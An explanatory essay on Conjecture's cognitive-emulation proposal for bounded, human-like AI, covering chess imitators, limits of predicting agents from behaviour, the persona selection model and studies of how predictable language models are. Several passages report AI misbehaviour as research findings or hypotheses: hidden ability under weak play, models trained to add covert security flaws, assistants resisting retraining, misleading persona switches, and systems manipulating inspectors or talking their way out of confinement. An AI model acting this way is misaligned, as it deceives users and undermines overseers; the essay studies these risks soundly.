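# Bounded AI systems that imitate human reasoning as a route to predictable behaviour

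## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Cognitive emulation (CoEm) is a proposal for building AI that works through problems roughly as a person would, and within roughly human limits. Conjecture published it in February 2023. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded the London company to work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people actually want. Others have made similar proposals, including Bounded AI from the research group Convergence Analysis. They all favour bounded systems, whose abilities and effects have upper limits that the builders can justify before anyone uses them. They also hope that people will be able to predict what such a system will do and where it will fail.

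### Search, scores and policies

Many AI systems generate possible actions, score each one and take the one with the highest score. The builder chooses how actions are scored, but does not choose the action itself, which is found by search. Suppose a cleaning robot's score is the weight of dirt it picks up. A narrow search finds the obvious action, vacuuming the floor. A wider search also finds that the robot can pick up more by emptying its bag onto the carpet and vacuuming again. Weight of dirt is a proxy goal, something measurable that stands in for what the builder wants and tracks it well enough in ordinary circumstances. Very high scores are often possible in cases where the proxy stops tracking what the builder wants. Open-ended optimisation, which is search for whatever scores highest with no limit on the means or on the extent of the search, will tend to find those cases.

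The strongest chess programs use the same procedure, examining enormous numbers of continuations and playing the best move they can find. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes these engines as decisively superhuman, often far from human play, and opaque even to experts. They are still harmless, because checkmate is exactly what the builder wants and the rules list every permitted move. When a company asks an AI system to raise its profits, higher profits may not be exactly what it wants, and it has no complete list of permitted actions.

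A chess grandmaster seldom looks at more than a hundred or so continuations before moving, and relies on having seen thousands of similar positions. Conjecture wants AI systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess", and wants the same for more important tasks.

Researchers describe a person's behaviour precisely using a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A machine can learn a policy in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, it tries actions, receives a numerical reward based on the outcome, and adjusts its policy to make well-rewarded actions more likely. In imitation learning, it adjusts its policy until the probabilities fit records of what a person did. The person is called the demonstrator, and the system is called the imitator.

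DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by reinforcement learning, playing against itself. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) took the AlphaZero design, trained it on games between people on the website Lichess, and removed the search through future moves, so that each move comes straight from the learned policy. The resulting system, Maia, predicts the move a human will play, whereas a chess engine is built to find the move that should be played.

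Language models, the systems behind chatbots, combine the two methods. A model first learns to predict the next fragment of text from the text before it, which makes it an imitator of the people who wrote its training data. Developers then usually adjust it with reinforcement learning, which makes it partly an optimiser too.

Anyone who wants to improve on human behaviour without leaving it far behind needs a measure of how far a policy has moved. The usual one is the KL divergence (after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler). Write β for the base policy, the learned model of what people do, and π for the new policy. Then, in a given situation,

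$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \beta) = \sum_{a} \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}$$

where the sum runs over the possible actions *a*. Take a chess position with two sensible moves, and suppose people capture a pawn 90% of the time and retreat 10% of the time. A new policy that chooses evenly between them has a divergence of 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. One that always captures scores only 0.11, since that is nearly what people do anyway. One that always retreats scores ln(1/0.1), about 2.30. An unchanged policy scores zero.

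Developers use this number as a penalty, so the system gains reward for doing well and loses some for straying from human behaviour. If people never take an action, β gives it probability zero and the penalty for taking it is infinite, which amounts to a ban. But the penalty grows slowly as actions become rarer. Always taking an action that people take once in a million times incurs a penalty of about 13.8, only six times the penalty for always taking the one-in-ten retreat.

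### What Conjecture proposed

Conjecture deliberately left most technical details out of its short post *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), on the grounds that other developers were racing towards more powerful AI and might use them. The proposal has five components.

The emulation is meant to be logical rather than physical, reproducing the steps of human thought without simulating neurons. Either a neural network or ordinary code can carry out a given step, so long as the outputs and effects are what a human mind would logically produce and nothing unaccounted for happens in the background. Conjecture calls such background behaviour a leak and draws a comparison with the programming language Rust, which protects programmers from a class of memory errors by default. Rust requires the keyword "unsafe" on any passage where that protection is off, so readers of the code know which passages to be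 suspicious of.

Conjecture uses the term "Magic" for computation that works without anyone knowing how, which includes most of modern machine learning. Developers generally obtain new abilities by adding more of it. Conjecture wants to add as little as possible and keep a record of where it is used and why, though it concedes that some will remain.

If a system's opaque parts are few and marked, its builders should be able to predict and bound its abilities. Conjecture holds that present methods allow neither. Known scaling trends don't show which abilities will appear as a model grows, and users were still discovering what GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could do long after its release.

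The bounds should keep the system in the human range. Conjecture argues for this range because it is familiar, not because people are especially good or robust. Laws, contracts and workplace procedures implicitly rely on the parties having roughly human abilities, and societies have long experience of how such parties go wrong. The proposal's test is therefore that if CoEms replace the people in any scheme, the scheme should keep working without any drastic change in how it behaves. For example, if a hospital has a second pharmacist check each prescription, a CoEm in that job should catch about the same errors, miss about the same ones, and refer the same doubtful cases upwards. A system that was far better at the work but occasionally made an error no pharmacist would make could fail the test, because the rest of the hospital has no defence against such errors.

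The last part of the proposal is a human-like willingness to be redirected. People will work hard at goals that others chose or that are nearly arbitrary. Conjecture gives the examples of paid workers, scientists, and speedrunners (players who compete to finish a video game in the shortest time). It expects human-like thinking to bring this flexibility fairly naturally, and to be mostly separable from emotions, values and desires.

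This last component has the least support of the five, and it is hard to reconcile with the replacement test. Conjecture notes in passing that laws and institutions rely on people's emotional, cultural and self-preserving constraints as well as on their limited abilities. Fines and prison deter people who want to avoid them, so a scheme that depended on deterrence would be less effective once a CoEm without desires replaced a person. Presumably the careful user whom Conjecture assumes, and the system's readability, would have to compensate.

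Conjecture calls the proposal only a "useful step towards a full alignment solution", and says that CoEms would not be agents one could leave alone to look after humanity's interests. It plans to use them, under supervision, to speed up work on the harder problems before anyone deploys a system more capable than people. A malicious or negligent user could still do great harm with one. Conjecture also expects progress to be slow, and again draws a comparison with chess, where IBM's Deep Blue needed a great deal of bespoke human work and the later AlphaZero was both stronger and in a sense simpler.

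A few months later, Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) gave slightly more engineering detail. The company would build libraries of human-level components, each for a specific task, using language models sparingly and keeping a person in the loop. It would avoid uncapped growth in model size, autonomous agents or swarms of them, large black boxes, and optimising a whole policy end to end. If this were done well, Conjecture wrote, the remaining danger would be misuse by people, since the builders would know what the system could do and why. Conjecture left most of the explanation of how to build the components to a 2024 roadmap.

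One commenter on Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* called it a list of things to wish for, with the "how" missing. Another objection concerned the chess example. The commenter, an amateur player, reported that most of the ability to see good moves comes from an intuition that can be trained but not put into words, with a little shallow search on top, and that AlphaZero was the first program that seemed to play as he did. If that is right, being good at chess for human reasons involves a good deal of opaque computation. Conjecture's own definition allows for this, as it counts much of human intuition as "Magic". Two of the five components therefore conflict wherever human skill is mostly intuition, and a builder has to decide which one to prioritise.

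### Outputs, reasoning and ability

Phrases such as "human-like AI" can refer to three different properties: copying what people do, copying how they reason, and staying within the limits of human ability. A system can have one without the others. Chess again provides clear examples, because ratings measure ability and websites record every move.

The traditional way to make a chess engine beatable is to limit how many moves ahead it looks. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested 15 versions of the engine Stockfish, each with a different limit, on how well they predicted the moves of players at various ratings. The stronger versions predicted better at almost every rating, so the best version for predicting a mediocre player's next move was one that would easily beat that player. Stopping AlphaZero-style training early did not help much either. The resulting programs matched human moves more often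 than the limited Stockfish did, but about equally often for players of every strength, so no version modelled a particular level. Reducing a system to human ability evidently does not make it produce human mistakes, which it would need to do to fail in ways people recognise.

Maia copies human mistakes. Its makers trained nine versions, one for each band of ratings, and each version predicted moves best for players rated near its own band. Monroe and colleagues report that the original Maia picks the move a person actually played 51.6% of the time, and that their successor, Maia-3, does so 57.1% of the time. These results concern only outputs, and Maia does not explicitly model the mental processes behind the moves, as *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) points out. The distinction is an old one in psychology. In *Elements of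 a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) said that a theory should predict how a problem solver performs and, separately, explain which processes and mechanisms produce that performance.

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, November 2026) found that a chess network can represent a threat internally and still play as if the threat were not there. The paper examined Maia-2, a version of Maia in which a single network takes the player's rating as an input and plays accordingly. The researchers collected more than a million positions in which the network blunders when set to a low rating and finds the best move when set to a high one. They then trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal activity. The classifiers were right about 96% of the time, and their accuracy hardly varied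 with the rating.

Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the network's last layer, which holds 8.2% of its parameters, with a separate version of the layer for each concept. At the lowest ratings, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. These figures do not describe ordinary games, because the test used positions where the rating makes a difference. The right answer was also always a move that Maia-2 already found at its highest setting, so the retraining made the low-rated version play like a strong human, but no better. Still, anyone who had taken that version's weak play for a limit on its ability would have been badly wrong, and a small change to the network would have been enough to show it.

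A system trained to imitate people can also outperform them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a network on transcripts of chess games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in the data. They proved that low-temperature sampling, which chooses the most likely move more often than it appears in the training data, can cause this. If players mostly agree on the good move but make different mistakes, always choosing the most popular move, as in a vote, removes the mistakes.

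Copying human reasoning would not guarantee human limits either. Another commenter on Conjecture's post observed that CoEms might run very fast and in many copies, making them something like a civilisation with thousands of years to plan. Together they could achieve far more than any person could, even though a person could take each individual step.

Conjecture wants all three properties and expects the reasoning to secure the other two, but its wording is inconsistent. The chess slogan and the July introduction are about reasoning, with systems that follow "the same reasoning processes that humans use". The definition of logical emulation instead requires that outputs and effects match, with no leaks, and doesn't specify the internal mechanism. An excellent Maia would qualify on outputs alone, and only the ban on leaks excludes it, so the definition depends heavily on being able to check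 what happens inside a system. Evidence about imitators therefore bears only partly on cognitive emulation, and it matters which of the three properties a given result concerns.

### Where the ideas came from

Conjecture does not claim credit for the component ideas, and says that the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, the research organisation Ought and, to a degree, Paul Christiano and others have proposed similar things. The earliest precursor is the work of the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon. Economists of the 1950s modelled people as perfect maximisers, but Simon wanted a theory of behaviour "compatible with the access to information and the computational capacities" that real organisms have (1955, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*). Chess was one of his examples, because playing it perfectly by calculation would require evaluating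 more positions than there are molecules in the universe. His alternative was satisficing, which means considering options until one is good enough and then stopping.

Conjecture would impose limits on machines that could do without them, unlike the unavoidable human limits Simon described. Simon also tried to build systems that imitate human reasoning. At the RAND Corporation in 1959, he, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw wrote what was, according to Dr. Dobb's, the first chess program meant to imitate how human grandmasters play. The engines that went on to beat the world champions owed their strength to massive search and later to neural networks. A sceptic commenting on the 2023 post cited this history, arguing that researchers had tried for decades to build AI out of understandable parts, and that it worked poorly until they gave up and turned to opaque methods.

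The modern safety discussion begins with Holden Karnofsky, who was running the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2012. That year he criticised the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation, for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool, which *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces, was Google Maps, which scores many routes and displays the best one, leaving the user free to ignore it. Karnofsky described each kind of program as a pair of instructions. Both programs first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person to consider, while the agent carries out the action.

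Readers noticed an obvious weakness in this design, which is that changing one instruction turns the tool into an agent. The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* adds that even a system confined to answering questions may give answers that manipulate its users, for instance into asking easier questions. Karnofsky's Tool AI kept the maximising calculation and left a person to decide what to do with the result, whereas Conjecture's objection, which led it to propose cognitive emulation, is to the calculation itself.

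K. Eric Drexler, an engineer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, took a third approach. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that advanced AI could be a large collection of services rather than a single mind with goals of its own. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. The standard example is translation. A translator benefits from knowing much about history, psychology and chemistry, but uses all of that knowledge to turn one text into another, and the job ends when the translation is done.

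Conjecture's July 2023 plan for libraries of task-specific components clearly draws on this picture, but it limits the systems' abilities as well as their tasks. Drexler limits only the task and lets the system be superintelligent at it. He also accepts opaque algorithms, provided that people control their inputs and outputs, and he warns that human learning can be a seriously misleading model for AI development. Conjecture wants systems whose internal reasoning people can read and which is modelled on human thought.

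Of the ideas related to the proposal, brain emulation is the easiest to confuse with it, partly because the names are similar. An "em", in the economist Robin Hanson's usage, is a simulation of a particular physical brain. According to Conjecture, the two have different grounds for trust. People who think an em would be safe trust the process that made it, because a faithful copy would act as the original person would, even if no one understood the computation inside it. A CoEm is not a copy of a particular person, so its safety has to come from people being able to understand the system they have built.

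## Why human-like reasoning is expected to be easier to predict

Conjecture never set out its case as a formal argument, but its posts amount to roughly this:

1. People already have good working models of other people. They can often tell what someone will do and where that person is likely to go wrong.
2. Laws and institutions keep harm within bounds among parties with human limits.
3. A system that reasons as people do, within human limits, will fail in the ways people fail.
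4. So people can foresee what such a system will do, and existing institutions can limit the harm when it goes wrong.

Premises 1 and 2 are about people. Whether they also hold for a CoEm depends on what it has in common with people. For institutions to work on it, it mainly needs human-like ability, including speed and numbers. Auditors can catch an embezzler who works at human speed, regardless of how the embezzler thinks. For prediction in familiar situations, human-like output is enough. A chess coach who knows how weak players play can predict Maia, which imitates human players, without knowing how it picks its moves. In an unfamiliar situation, the coach has no record to go by and would need to know how the system reasons. Only premise 3 requires human-like reasoning itself, because a system that merely reproduces recorded behaviour might do anything in situations the records don't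 cover.

### Predicting from behaviour alone

One commenter on the 2023 post argued that people are a poor model for predictable AI because they can't see into one another's minds, are hard to talk out of fixed beliefs, are easy to manipulate, and have unreliable ethics. Conjecture can accept part of this, since its case rests on people being familiar rather than robust. But people may behave acceptably only in a narrow range of conditions. *Human safety problem*, a wiki page of collected remarks, quotes one saying that humans are "safe" only in the sense that they have passed certain tests on "a very narrow distribution of inputs". Another remark there is that friendliness often breaks down when someone gains power.

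A person can try to predict what a friend will do in an unfamiliar situation by imagining being in it themselves. This works to the extent that the two minds are alike, and it is probably the best reason for wanting an AI to reason like a human.

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how well an observer can predict an agent without any such insight. They assume the agent acts as if it had a world model, a set of rules for how each thing in its surroundings causally depends on others. The agent always takes the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model, and the observer knows what counts as utility. The agent is also "grounded", meaning its beliefs about the effects of each decision are correct in the setting where the observer watched it. Finally, the observer has seen the results of every available decision,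 including those the agent seldom takes, whereas real observers usually have less information.

Their running example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Among the patients in the record, A helps 40% and B helps 60%, so the AI prefers B. A hospital then wants to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a healthy level. Bellot and colleagues constructed two world models that agree on everything observable about the original patients and disagree about the new ones:

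| | Helped by A | Helped by B |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, either world model | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, first world model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, second world model | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first model would choose B for the new patients and one with the second would choose A, but the observer can't tell which model the AI has. Both models fit the evidence because only 40% of the original patients had healthy blood pressure, and nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond if theirs were healthy. Among the 40%, B did better by an amount equal to 20% of all patients. The other 60% might all do better on B or all on A, so B's overall advantage lies somewhere between 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8.

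More generally, let *q* be the share of past cases that already had the feature which the new setting imposes on everyone. Let *g* be one decision's advantage over another within those cases, counted as a share of all cases. If the decisions don't themselves affect the feature, and the observer knows nothing further about the individual case, the advantage Δ in the new setting satisfies

$$g-(1-q)\;\le\;\Delta\;\le\;g+(1-q)$$

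The observer can rule out the inferior decision only if *g* is greater than 1 − *q*. Since *g* can't exceed *q*, more than half the cases in the record must already have resembled the new setting. Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one; the medical AI meets neither definition.

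Prediction is harder under less ideal conditions. If the observer knows which factors have changed but not how, no amount of past behaviour rules out any decision. If the AI's beliefs about the original patients may be slightly wrong (by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between distributions), the range for B's advantage widens to between about −0.55 and 0.88. If the AI pursues a proxy whose relation to the recorded outcome is unknown, the record is useless. Records from several settings narrow the range, and so does knowing what the AI's world model treats as causing what.

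In the medical example, anyone who could read the AI's world model would know which treatment it will choose. This is a good argument for Conjecture's preference for systems whose reasoning people can follow, but it applies equally to any readable reasoning, including an alien world model written out plainly. Human-likeness helps by narrowing the range of world models an observer has to consider. The bounds allow for every world model that fits the data, however odd, whereas someone predicting a human doctor would dismiss most of them, knowing roughly what doctors believe. An observer could do the same for an AI with a doctor's beliefs, but would first need reason to think it has those beliefs, and by the same theorem its past behaviour may not provide one.

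The result is also about agents that maximise utility, whereas a CoEm is supposed to think more like a person, which may include settling for an option that is good enough. Bellot and colleagues consider an agent that overlooks small differences in utility and find it harder to predict, because the observer can rule out a decision only when another is better by a clear margin. How well people predict current systems is a separate, empirical question.

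### Institutions designed around people

Conjecture wrote that people have a lot of experience building safe and beneficial systems within the human range. Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to alignment forums, replied that a major reason for the present trouble is that people don't know how to do this. Dai pointed out that companies made up of ordinary people were racing to build dangerous AI, as were organisations whose stated purpose was safety, and that Conjecture itself had cited the race as its reason for secrecy. Someone answered that, unlike in Victorian times, food companies no longer routinely poison their customers and medicine does more good than harm. Another commenter responded with a list of drugs that regulators had approved and later withdrawn.

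The argument can hold even if institutions are bad at handling people, because they may be much worse at handling unfamiliar kinds of agents. Their experience with people also took a long time to acquire. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) gives the example of commercial aviation, which now has about one fatal accident per 16 million flights, but took 50 years to cut its death rate per kilometre travelled roughly a hundredfold. If an AI system failed in the ways people do, its users could still apply some of what such industries have learned.

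Dai's objection is more damaging to the hope of limiting harm. Procedures that catch a careless employee might catch a careless CoEm, but they wouldn't stop a company from using obedient CoEms to race harder. Another critic made a similar point, that the proposal adds brainpower to the economic system without fixing the system. Premise 2 therefore covers less than its wording suggests, since it mainly concerns the individual system that goes wrong rather than the organisation that owns it.

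Speed and numbers cause problems even if every system behaves well. At a thousand times human speed, an eight-hour working day takes 29 seconds, and a thousand such copies would do a million years of work in a year. One sceptic argued that a single CoEm at human speed offers little that an employer couldn't get by hiring someone, while a thousand of them at a thousand times human speed are in effect a different AI system. Knowing how each copy thinks would not let anyone predict what they will eventually do, just as knowing how scientists think doesn't let us predict the science of the next millennium.

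Much smaller differences could matter too. Another commenter observed that authoritarian governments survive partly because protesters need time to find one another and organise, which lets police break up a small protest before it grows. No law requires that delay, and a CoEm that answers every message at once would remove it. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* concludes more generally that AI systems communicate and decide too fast for society to rely on existing institutions alone.

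A natural reply is to limit the speed and number of CoEms as well as their skill. Conjecture's replacement test arguably already requires this, since an office whose clerks worked a thousand times faster would not go on as before. The dilemma also leaves out the cases between the two it considers. For example, fifty CoEms working at ordinary speed would be much like a department. But these limits are settings that someone can change. In a 2023 interview, Leahy said he expected it to be straightforward to make a CoEm superhumanly intelligent by changing variables, and that the safety case would then fail. Whether anyone would keep to the limits depends on how much they would lose by doing so.

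Nobody knows the upper limit of human ability either. People were bad at arithmetic until they had positional numerals, then became surprisingly good at it with the same brains. One commenter noted that humans can persuade a guard to open the door, so a system well inside the human range might talk its way out of confinement. Another suggested a simple law that an AI may do nothing you couldn't pay an employee to do. That law would still allow the skills of a brilliant codebreaker or a gifted fraudster, because an employer with enough money can hire one.

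A builder could avoid some of this by setting each limit at what an ordinary member of the relevant profession can do, rather than at the human maximum, but learning would remain a problem. Three readers who drew up questions for Conjecture compared the system to a child, saying that someone who fully understood a two-year-old's brain could tell what the child can do now, but not what the same brain will do at thirty. A bound established before deployment may therefore not last unless the builder prevents a CoEm from learning on the job.

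### Failing in human ways

Conjecture wants systems that are as safe as humans, and for the same reasons. One reader asked whether this requires knowing what those reasons are. The makers of a brain emulation could do without that knowledge, but a CoEm's designers need to know which parts of human thinking prevent accidents, because they choose which parts to reproduce and which, such as most emotions, to leave out. For example, a pharmacist who queries an odd prescription may do it out of fear of hurting someone. Without that fear, the pharmacist could reason about drugs just as well but might not query the prescription.

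The designers could reply that they don't need a complete theory of human safety, because they can leave out one trait at a time and check whether the system still refers the same doubtful cases to a colleague. This would work for cases like those in testing. For unusual cases, they would face the medical observer's difficulty again and have to find out what the system had in place of fear.

Some of the best evidence that a machine can acquire human failings comes from language models, which acquired them without anyone deliberately putting them there. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out a view that Anthropic's researchers and others had held informally for years. On this view, a network that learns to predict human text has to learn to simulate the people and characters in it, and later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant.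 The view implies that users mostly interact with the Assistant and can reason about it as they would about a person in a story, even though the network producing the story is nothing like a person.

The model explains some odd experimental results. Researchers trained language models to insert security flaws into code without telling the user, and in unrelated conversations the models began to express a wish to harm people. This did not happen when the users in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code. Training on archaic bird names led a model to claim that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late 1870s. Marks and colleagues explain these results by asking what sort of character would give the trained answer. Someone who secretly adds security flaws to code is probably malicious, someone who adds them on request is being helpful, and someone who uses archaic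 bird names probably lives in the nineteenth century.

If an assistant reasons like a human, people can predict some of its behaviour from what they know of other people. An assistant with a settled dislike of harmful requests will probably also dislike the idea of being retrained to comply with them. Training an assistant to falsely claim not to know confidential instructions should make it more willing to lie elsewhere. Dangerous behaviour should come from recognisable traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, which gives investigators an idea of what to look for.

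These predictions cover what the Assistant is trying to do, but not its mistakes, which are the subject of premise 3. Models have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 despite handling advanced mathematics, and have miscounted the letters in "strawberry". Marks and colleagues compare such errors to that of a scientist in a novel who says that water boils at 50°C because the novelist thinks so. The Assistant is a human-like character, but these errors come from its author, a neural network. A hospital prepared for a human pharmacist's errors would therefore be unprepared for some errors made by an assistant with a pharmacist's personality.

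The Assistant may also be only part of the system. Marks and colleagues describe a network that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Its developers train it to be well informed but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, the system misleads its users even though neither character is lying, and someone who examined the characters for dishonesty would find none.

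In one experiment, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's unfinished message about a coin flip, in which heads meant a probability exercise and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water. When the model continued the message, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, the base model, before later training, typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences had affected text written in the user's voice, for which the researchers saw several possible explanations.

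In the forum discussion of *the persona selection model*, one critic objected that the model explains results after the fact. If training on insecure code had not changed behaviour elsewhere, its supporters could have said that most people who write insecure code are careless and mean well. Marks answered that the flaws in the training examples were too blatant for that explanation, and that the bird names would be even harder to explain away. The critic accepted the point about the bird names but still wanted predictions made in advance. That seems a reasonable demand of a theory meant for forecasting, particularly when its supporters can attribute awkward results to the author's limitations.

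The model might also become less accurate as developers do more reinforcement learning, which can teach a network behaviour that no character in its training text showed. Marks and colleagues had the impression that a large increase in reinforcement learning during 2025 had not made the model less accurate, but they are unsure about the future. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the model but argues that it fails for AI far beyond human ability, because the training text contains no real superintelligence to imitate and repeated reward for solving programming problems is nothing like the way a person grows wiser. Someone replied that developers could aim for human-level AI safety researchers instead, which is close to what Conjecture has in mind. The objection about superintelligence is a fairly good argument for staying within the human range.

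Language-model assistants are still far from what Conjecture proposed. Their human-likeness is a by-product of opaque computation, and it includes the emotions that Conjecture hoped to leave out. These emotions may be hard to remove by training. Marks and colleagues warn that a model trained to deny having feelings may come to simulate a character who has feelings but hides them, and who might resent the developer for it.

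### The case against modelling people

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant took almost the opposite position in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), arguing for more research on AI that models people as little as possible. They counted imitating human thinking as modelling people, so their argument covers CoEms.

Suppose an AI system designs a city's transport network, and experts inspect the plan and approve of it. If the system knows about transport but nothing about people, the plan is probably good. If it also knows what experts approve of, their approval is weaker evidence, because the system may have used that knowledge to make the plan look good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers, which makes the mark a less reliable measure of how well the student knows the subject.

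Their other main concern is that an ordinary bug could turn a system that models people well into one that manipulates them, because the two designs differ only slightly. A wrong plus or minus sign in the goal of a system that models only puzzles would produce bad puzzles, but the same mistake in a system that models what people value could make it pursue what they most want to avoid.

If overseers can predict a CoEm by imagining themselves in its place, it may be able to predict them in the same way, which could help it manipulate them. Conjecture could answer that its overseers would have a second check, because they would read the system's reasoning as well as judge its results. But Kumar and Garrabrant point out that whenever people reject a system that fails inspection and try another, they favour systems that pass, including any that pass by fooling them. Kumar and Garrabrant think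 this effect is weaker than the effect of a system that itself optimises for approval, but it would apply to inspections of reasoning too. Conjecture could also answer that a manipulator of roughly human skill is at least a familiar danger, but human fraudsters do a great deal of damage.

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that human models are difficult to avoid. The designer of a transport network can hardly avoid knowing something about the people who will use it, and even abstract puzzles reveal something about whoever set them. Vague requests are also hard to turn into exact specifications without a model of what the person meant. In a later conversation, Garrabrant and Rohin Shah of DeepMind discussed another difficulty, which is that a system will tend to learn about the people who supervise its thinking in order to satisfy them. A developer who wanted to keep human models out would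 therefore have to give up much of the supervision that cognitive emulation depends on.

Which principle is better probably depends on the task. A theorem prover needs no knowledge of people, a program can check its proofs, and making it think like a mathematician would add risk for little benefit. A pharmacist's assistant needs some model of people because it has to deal with doctors who write ambiguous instructions and patients who forget their doses. Kumar and Garrabrant recommend deciding early whether to model humans, since it should be done either very well or not at all. Conjecture's 2023 plan to build its components partly from language models had already committed it to modelling people, because those models learn about people from almost all of their training text.

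## How well people can predict today's systems

People who give a task to an AI system are predicting that it will do the task well enough. Most users have to generalise from only a few earlier answers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people make these generalisations in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Each person in their survey estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer one question correctly, then saw how it had answered another and could revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such responses, on questions from 79 tasks.

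Most random pairs of questions left people's estimates unchanged, so the researchers looked for pairs that did change them. The changes followed regular patterns. Given one pair that changed people's estimates and one that didn't, BERT, a small language model trained on the survey, correctly identified the pair that did about 81% of the time. A simpler method that used only whether the earlier answer was right did so 60% of the time.

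Vafa and colleagues then used BERT as a stand-in for people and compared its expectations with the answers of eight real models. Write *y* = 1 if the model answers a question correctly and *y* = 0 if it doesn't, and let *b* be the user's estimate of the chance that it will. The score for that question is

$$\ell_\alpha = y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

and the researchers scaled the average so that perfect foresight scores 1. The weight α sets how much misplaced confidence matters. It corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when *b* is at least α/(1+α). For a user with a threshold of 50%, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight (0.569) and the much weaker Alpaca had the worst (0.466). At a threshold of 99% the order reversed, with GPT-4 last on 0.379 and Alpaca first on 0.392.

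The researchers concluded that large models can induce false confidence, but the reversal is slight. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong, so 0.379 means that the simulated user gave GPT-4 about a 62% chance of being right on those questions, compared with about 61% for Alpaca. With only 500 sampled pairs of questions, a gap this small might be due to chance. More notably, the simulated user was about equally overconfident in all eight models.

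Some of Llama-2's failures show why people find it hard to predict. It correctly worked out how much of a pay rise a household would spend, then got basic arithmetic wrong. It kept track of footballers swapping positions in one puzzle but lost track in a nearly identical one. A teacher would expect a student who could do the first task in each pair to manage the second.

### Easy tasks and hard ones

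In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested whether 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families err mainly on tasks that people find hard. If they did, users could at least trust them with easy ones. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science questions, and practical jobs such as reformatting a list. The researchers rated each item's difficulty from 0 to 100 by how often people would expect an average person to fail at it. They gave the models each item in 15 wordings and sorted about 4.2 million answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant (no real answer).

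Models made more errors on items that people expected to be hard, but they also failed at very easy ones, and larger models hardly improved there. GPT-4's gains over its predecessor came mostly on items of medium or high difficulty, and no LLaMA model got 60% of the easiest items right. The main exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. The newer models, which developers had trained to be more helpful, gave wrong answers in many cases where older ones had given none.

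In a second study by Zhou and colleagues, people judged whether the models' answers were correct. They reliably caught errors only in easy additions and in a wider range of anagrams, where checking is simple. Most participants were not experts, so professionals might have caught more.

Two models can be equally accurate without being equally predictable. Suppose each gets 80 sums out of 100 right. One fails on the 20 longest, while the other fails on 20 with nothing obvious in common. Users of the first will soon learn to give it only short sums, but users of the second have to check every answer.

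The models in these two studies date from 2023 or earlier. Since then, developers have built reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. MIT News describes these models as suddenly much better at mathematics and complex problems, so the old error rates don't show how often current systems make mistakes. Nobody seems to have repeated either study with the newer models to test whether people have become better at predicting the errors that remain.

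### Algorithms that people predict well

People can predict some very complex systems. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,250 people in the United States and assigned each one of 25 algorithms for ranking political posts on social media. Participants saw which posts the algorithm put at the top and bottom of a feed, but not the rule it used. After some practice with feedback, they predicted which of two new posts it would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time.

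The researchers expected people to predict an algorithm well only if it met three conditions: it used a single idea, that idea came readily to mind, and the algorithm applied it much as the person would. Participants were right 85% of the time for the five algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% of the time, on average, for the other twenty. Accuracy was at least 79.6% for each of the five and at most 61.6% for each of the twenty.

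Complexity mattered surprisingly little. One of the five used GPT-4o, a large language model, to rank posts by writing quality. The twenty included a rule that ranked posts by the share of commas in their punctuation.

Part of this result is close to true by definition, because someone who thinks of the right idea and applies it as the algorithm does will predict well. Several of the twenty also had random noise added to their rankings, which no forecaster could predict. The comma rule is better evidence, as it had no noise and people failed only because they didn't think of commas. They would presumably have done well if told the rule. Across the whole experiment, participants who described their algorithm completely correctly got 97.5% of their predictions right.

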